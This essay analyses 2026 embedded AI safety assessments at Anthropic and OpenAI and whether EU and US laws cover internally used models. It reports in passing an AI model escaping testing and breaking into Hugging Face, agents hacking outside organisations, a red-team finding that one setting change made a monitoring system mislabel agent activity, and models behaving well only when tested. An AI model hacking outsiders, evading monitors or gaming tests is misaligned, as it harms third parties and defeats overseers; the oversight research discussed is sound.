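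*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, describes the first two attempts. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its AI agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel the agents' activity, which made monitoring much less likely. An outsider without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have struggled to find the flaw.

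The result was less alarming than it sounds because, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current AI models do their hardest reasoning in writing, so METR concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for them.

In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. Being on site was of limited use because they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

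Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously and cover how companies monitor their internal AI agents, how they limit what those agents can do, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and evaluators would say when a redaction affected their conclusions.

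The terms that two companies announced that autumn come fairly close. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research itself as assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

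Redactions can still leave the public with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers learned that the evidence existed and what METR concluded from it, but they couldn't judge whether METR was right.

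Access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report let METR check the company's public statements against its private ones. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version that the speed-up had plausibly exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

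METR had reached a similarly uneasy conclusion in October when it reviewed the report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. It attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

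Risk that is low only because capabilities are limited may not stay low for long if those capabilities are growing twice as fast as before. Faster growth also makes it more important that warnings reach a government quickly. Apollo wanted an agency to receive test results before internal use began, at least when national security was at stake. Charnock and colleagues would send serious concerns first to the company's board or another oversight body, and to a government only if those channels failed.

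## Whether the law reaches models that are never released

A company that agrees to share information with a government can change its mind unless a law requires it to continue. Apollo Research read more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union to see whether any might already cover internal use. It looked mainly at how each text defined "deploy" and "deployer". A company whose own staff use a model it hasn't released has deployed that model if "deploy" means use, but not if it means release.

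Most of the definitions of deployment were broad. Three US Senate bills and one Vermont bill counted a company as a deployer if it ran an AI system for itself, usually with the words "for internal use". Colorado's AI Act and many other state bills defined deploying an AI system as using it. The Vermont bill would have required a risk assessment before deployment and every two years afterwards, plus test results one, six and twelve months after deployment.

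Apollo was showing that the wording allowed these readings, not recommending them. A footnote lists 18 texts that support them, but only three, the EU's AI Act and two Colorado statutes, were law in April 2025. Virginia's governor had vetoed another of the 18 about three weeks before Apollo published.

### Rules about decisions

A law's definition of "deployer" determines who has to comply, but even under a broad definition, a company's duties may have little to do with AI research. All seven state bills listed in Apollo's appendix define a deployer as someone who uses AI to make "consequential decisions", meaning decisions that seriously affect people's lives, such as whether to hire them or give them a loan.

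These bills could apply to an AI company without addressing the dangers that Apollo describes. Apollo gives the example of a company that uses a new AI system to divide tasks among its research engineers. Under a bill in Washington State, that could count as a consequential decision, so the company couldn't use the system if it contributed to unjustified discrimination between the engineers. But the ban on discrimination wouldn't help if the same system did the engineers' research for them and sabotaged the next model.

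### The argument from the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more promising because it has rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm, have to assess and reduce that risk.

A provider can bring an AI system under the Act by placing it on the market, which means making it commercially available in the EU for the first time, or by putting it into service, which means supplying it for first use. The definition of putting into service, in Article 3(11), includes supply "for own use", which Apollo read as covering internal deployment.

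Apollo then addressed two possible objections. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a system enters service. Apollo argued that this exclusion ends once staff can use the system, even if they use it to develop other models. Recital 25 excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law, and the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that recitals can't override a law's articles. Apollo concluded that Recital 25 couldn't exempt a system already in service.

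The principle is correct, but it doesn't help here because Article 2(6), a binding provision, contains the same exemption. Apollo's report does not account for that provision.

The report also blurred the difference between models and systems. A model is the trained network, while a system adds the software, tools and permissions that make it usable. Article 2(1) covers providers who put systems into service, but it covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place those models on the market. Apollo joined fragments of the article so that "putting into service" appeared to apply to both. The distinction matters because the systemic-risk duties apply to models, while the Act's main duties for systems concern listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, which don't include AI research.

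### Apollo's second reading

One of the report's authors returned to the question in December 2025. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, treated Article 2(6) as the main exception and dealt separately with models. He still called the Act's application to internal deployment an open question, but he found four ways to argue for it. Suppose a Californian company has an office in Dublin:

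1. The company puts a system into service for its own use when it gives the Dublin staff access.
2. It might also be placing the system on the market, if "commercial activity" includes using a product in one's own business. Pistillo took this meaning from other EU product rules and admitted that it stretches the ordinary sense of the phrase.
3. The Act covers deployers located in the EU, and the Dublin office is using the system.
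4. If only the Californian staff use the system but send its research results to Dublin, its output is being used in the EU.

All four arguments depend on a link to Europe. The company could avoid the first three by limiting access to its staff in California. The fourth might be harder to avoid if an internal model wrote code for a product that the company later sold in the EU, though Pistillo's example involves only sharing results with European staff.

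For general-purpose models, Pistillo relied on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Internal models usually run inside a system, since an automated researcher needs to read files and run code. If the first argument works for the system, the Act covers the model too.

The next sentence of the recital is a problem for this argument. It exempts a company's own model from the obligations for models when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo quoted this only in a footnote. He also cited European Commission guidelines that list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market, but he left out the conditions. According to the law firm Freshfields, the example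 covers only internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

Other lawyers have therefore started from the opposite presumption. In *Are you a GPAI model provider*, the law firm Weil asks whether the Act applies to a general-purpose model used only internally and answers "Generally, no", subject to the same two conditions.

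Pistillo didn't use the sentence in Recital 97 that helps him most, which states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" (in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The sentence comes straight after the exception for internal processes, so "always" suggests that the exception doesn't protect the most capable models. A company could reply that no obligations are relevant until a model is on the market. It could also repeat Apollo's earlier point that recitals can't override articles. Courts do use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but the case for covering internal models depends heavily on this recital.

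Even without the word "always", automated research might meet the condition about products. If a company sells a model that an internal model largely designed, the internal model was arguably essential to the product. The company could answer that its engineers could have designed the product without it, but that becomes less convincing as AI does more of the research.

### Which research is exempt?

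Article 2(6) exempts a system or model only if it was both built and put to use solely for scientific research. Heron, the imaginary model that 200 engineers use for coding, wouldn't qualify, but a model that a company trained only to do AI research might.

Pistillo argued that such a model would usually fall outside the exemption too, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. The Act defines neither term, so he turned to the EU's regulation on chemicals. That regulation treats research as scientific if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and as product-oriented if it is done to develop a product or scale up its production.

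Applied to AI, this would exempt small experiments such as "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a flaw, like a hidden objective, in order to study it. It would not exempt work on making training more efficient.

The comparison is weaker on size, as Pistillo acknowledged. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific. The EU's data protection law also takes a broad view of scientific research, which includes privately funded work and technological development. Purpose is also hard to determine. A researcher might discover a new way for models to learn and publish it as science, and the company might then build its next product on it.

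These disputes matter less for a model that the company eventually sells in Europe. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. Companies have so far brought their strongest models to market, so this commitment could cover many models during their months of internal use. It helps less with a model that designs its successor and is then retired without being released.

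### The first case

The break-in at Hugging Face made this a practical question. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) pointed out that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. She argued that the Act may cover models that a company never releases, and that companies can't assume such models are exempt.

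The Commission gained power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the cases raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

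OpenAI was testing its models when they broke in, so the exclusion for testing in Article 2(8) is an obvious defence. The exclusion applies only before a system enters service, though, so it might not cover a model that OpenAI's researchers were already using for other work. It also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", according to the text of the article in ETO's database of AI laws. The models did reach the real world, but OpenAI hadn't intended them to, and a court would have to decide whether its intent matters.

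Reporting duties are also uncertain. Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI's incident was a break-in that did visible damage to another company, but if an internal model weakened its own monitoring, outsiders might see no sign of it.

### Laws that mention internal use

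California took a more direct approach with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. Apollo's April report had mentioned an earlier version, but only for its whistleblower protections. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's paper, links the California law to growing research and policy interest in internal deployment, but doesn't claim that the April report led to it.

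SB 53 defines "deploy" narrowly, as making a model available to a third party. Under Apollo's method of reading definitions, it would look like a law that misses internal use. But it covers internal use through separate duties, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, set out section by section. Large developers have to:

- publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight
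- review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company
- send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of internal risks, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and state whether internal use was involved
- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates on any investigation.

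This is close to Apollo's targeted transparency, because the government gets confidential details and the public gets an outline. But it has no equivalent of Apollo's independent board, and the company still decides whether to use the model.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes nearly the same duties for internal use as California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and, unlike California's law, requires them to register with the state. It lacks California's whistleblower protection and applies only to models with some connection to New York.

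The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill, shows how a definition can defeat a law's purpose. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for scheming and loss of control, and would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Its main sanction is a ban on deployment by developers who don't comply, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not affect a developer that never released its model.

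### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper examined these three American texts alongside the EU's rules and found three recurring gaps. The first is unclear scope. Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, so a company could argue that months of use by a small research team don't qualify. Kwon and Casper suggest that a law could instead count the total computing power a company has used to run a model. The total would be hard to dispute, but this test might cover a harmless system that runs constantly and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

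The second gap is that internal models change between assessments. A company could assess a model in January, then spend February training it on internal code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model might be much more capable, even though no single change was large enough to report. Under both the American state laws and the EU code, the company largely decides which changes matter.

The third is that regulators may not know what to ask for. Users and researchers find problems in released models, but an internal model leaves few public traces. The Department of Energy couldn't request a model's weights without knowing the model existed. Officials could use New York's register to see which companies to watch, but not which models those companies had. California's summaries describe internal risks, but the state doesn't receive the underlying test data and has no independent way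 to check the summaries. The embedded assessors now working at Anthropic and OpenAI could do some of that checking, though neither state's law requires companies to admit them.

Kwon and Casper's account of EU law is less consistent. They accept that most internal general-purpose models would count as placed on the market once they were part of a working system. Later they say that regulators wouldn't receive detailed reports on internal-only models, because the duty to report begins when a model is placed on the market. If the first claim is correct, that duty should apply to most internal models once they are part of a working system.

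Their paper also isn't independent support for Apollo's view of European law, because they cite both of Apollo's papers, follow Pistillo closely on the AI Act and thank him for his comments. Their work on the American texts adds more, because it covers laws and a bill that didn't exist in their present form when Apollo published its report. Concern about internal deployment has also spread to Britain, where *Guardrails for growth*, from a House of Commons committee, lists it among the gaps in AI regulation.

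### Permission before use

None of these laws requires a company to get permission before using a model internally. Apollo found several US regulators in other industries that grant similar permission.

| Product | What is needed before testing or use |
|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens and toxins | Registration with the health department, a security check, and plans for security, biosafety and emergencies |
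| New chemicals in test marketing | An exemption from the Environmental Protection Agency, based on evidence of safety and stated limits on the quantity and the number of people exposed |
| New pesticides | An experimental use permit, based on earlier tests for toxicity and environmental harm |
| Experimental aircraft | A special certificate that limits where the aircraft can fly |
| Test reactors | A construction permit and an operating licence, each supported by a safety analysis |

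An AI model, like these products, can harm outsiders before anyone buys it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The limits on test marketing also resemble those in Apollo's internal usage policy.

Apollo's choice of cases makes oversight before sale look more widespread than it is. After surveying several industries, Apollo concentrated on cases where regulators already oversaw products before they were sold. These cases show that such oversight is possible, but not how common it is. Ordinary software companies, for example, routinely use their own unreleased products without asking anyone for permission.

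The chemical rules are also looser than they appear in the table. A manufacturer that makes small quantities of a new substance solely for research doesn't have to notify the agency. It does have to assess the health risks itself and warn the people exposed. This gives it about as much discretion as an AI company has under its own safety policy.

Permits are also harder to write for AI than for chemicals. A company can retrain a model every day after an agency approves it, whereas a chemical's composition stays the same. Quantity limits, such as the number of kilograms allowed in a chemical test, are hard to apply to a model that a company can copy thousands of times in an afternoon. Limits on computing power could serve a similar purpose, although computing power measures how much a model runs, not how dangerous it is. Test results are weaker evidence too, because a model, unlike a pesticide,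 can behave well just because it is being tested.

Test reactors are a better precedent for Apollo's purposes, though it discusses them only in an appendix because nuclear accidents tend to be more localised. A reactor built for research needs a different class of licence from a commercial power reactor, but largely the same rules apply on safety, incident reporting and inspections. Doing research doesn't give the operator a general exemption, whereas under the EU's AI Act a research purpose could exempt an internal model entirely.
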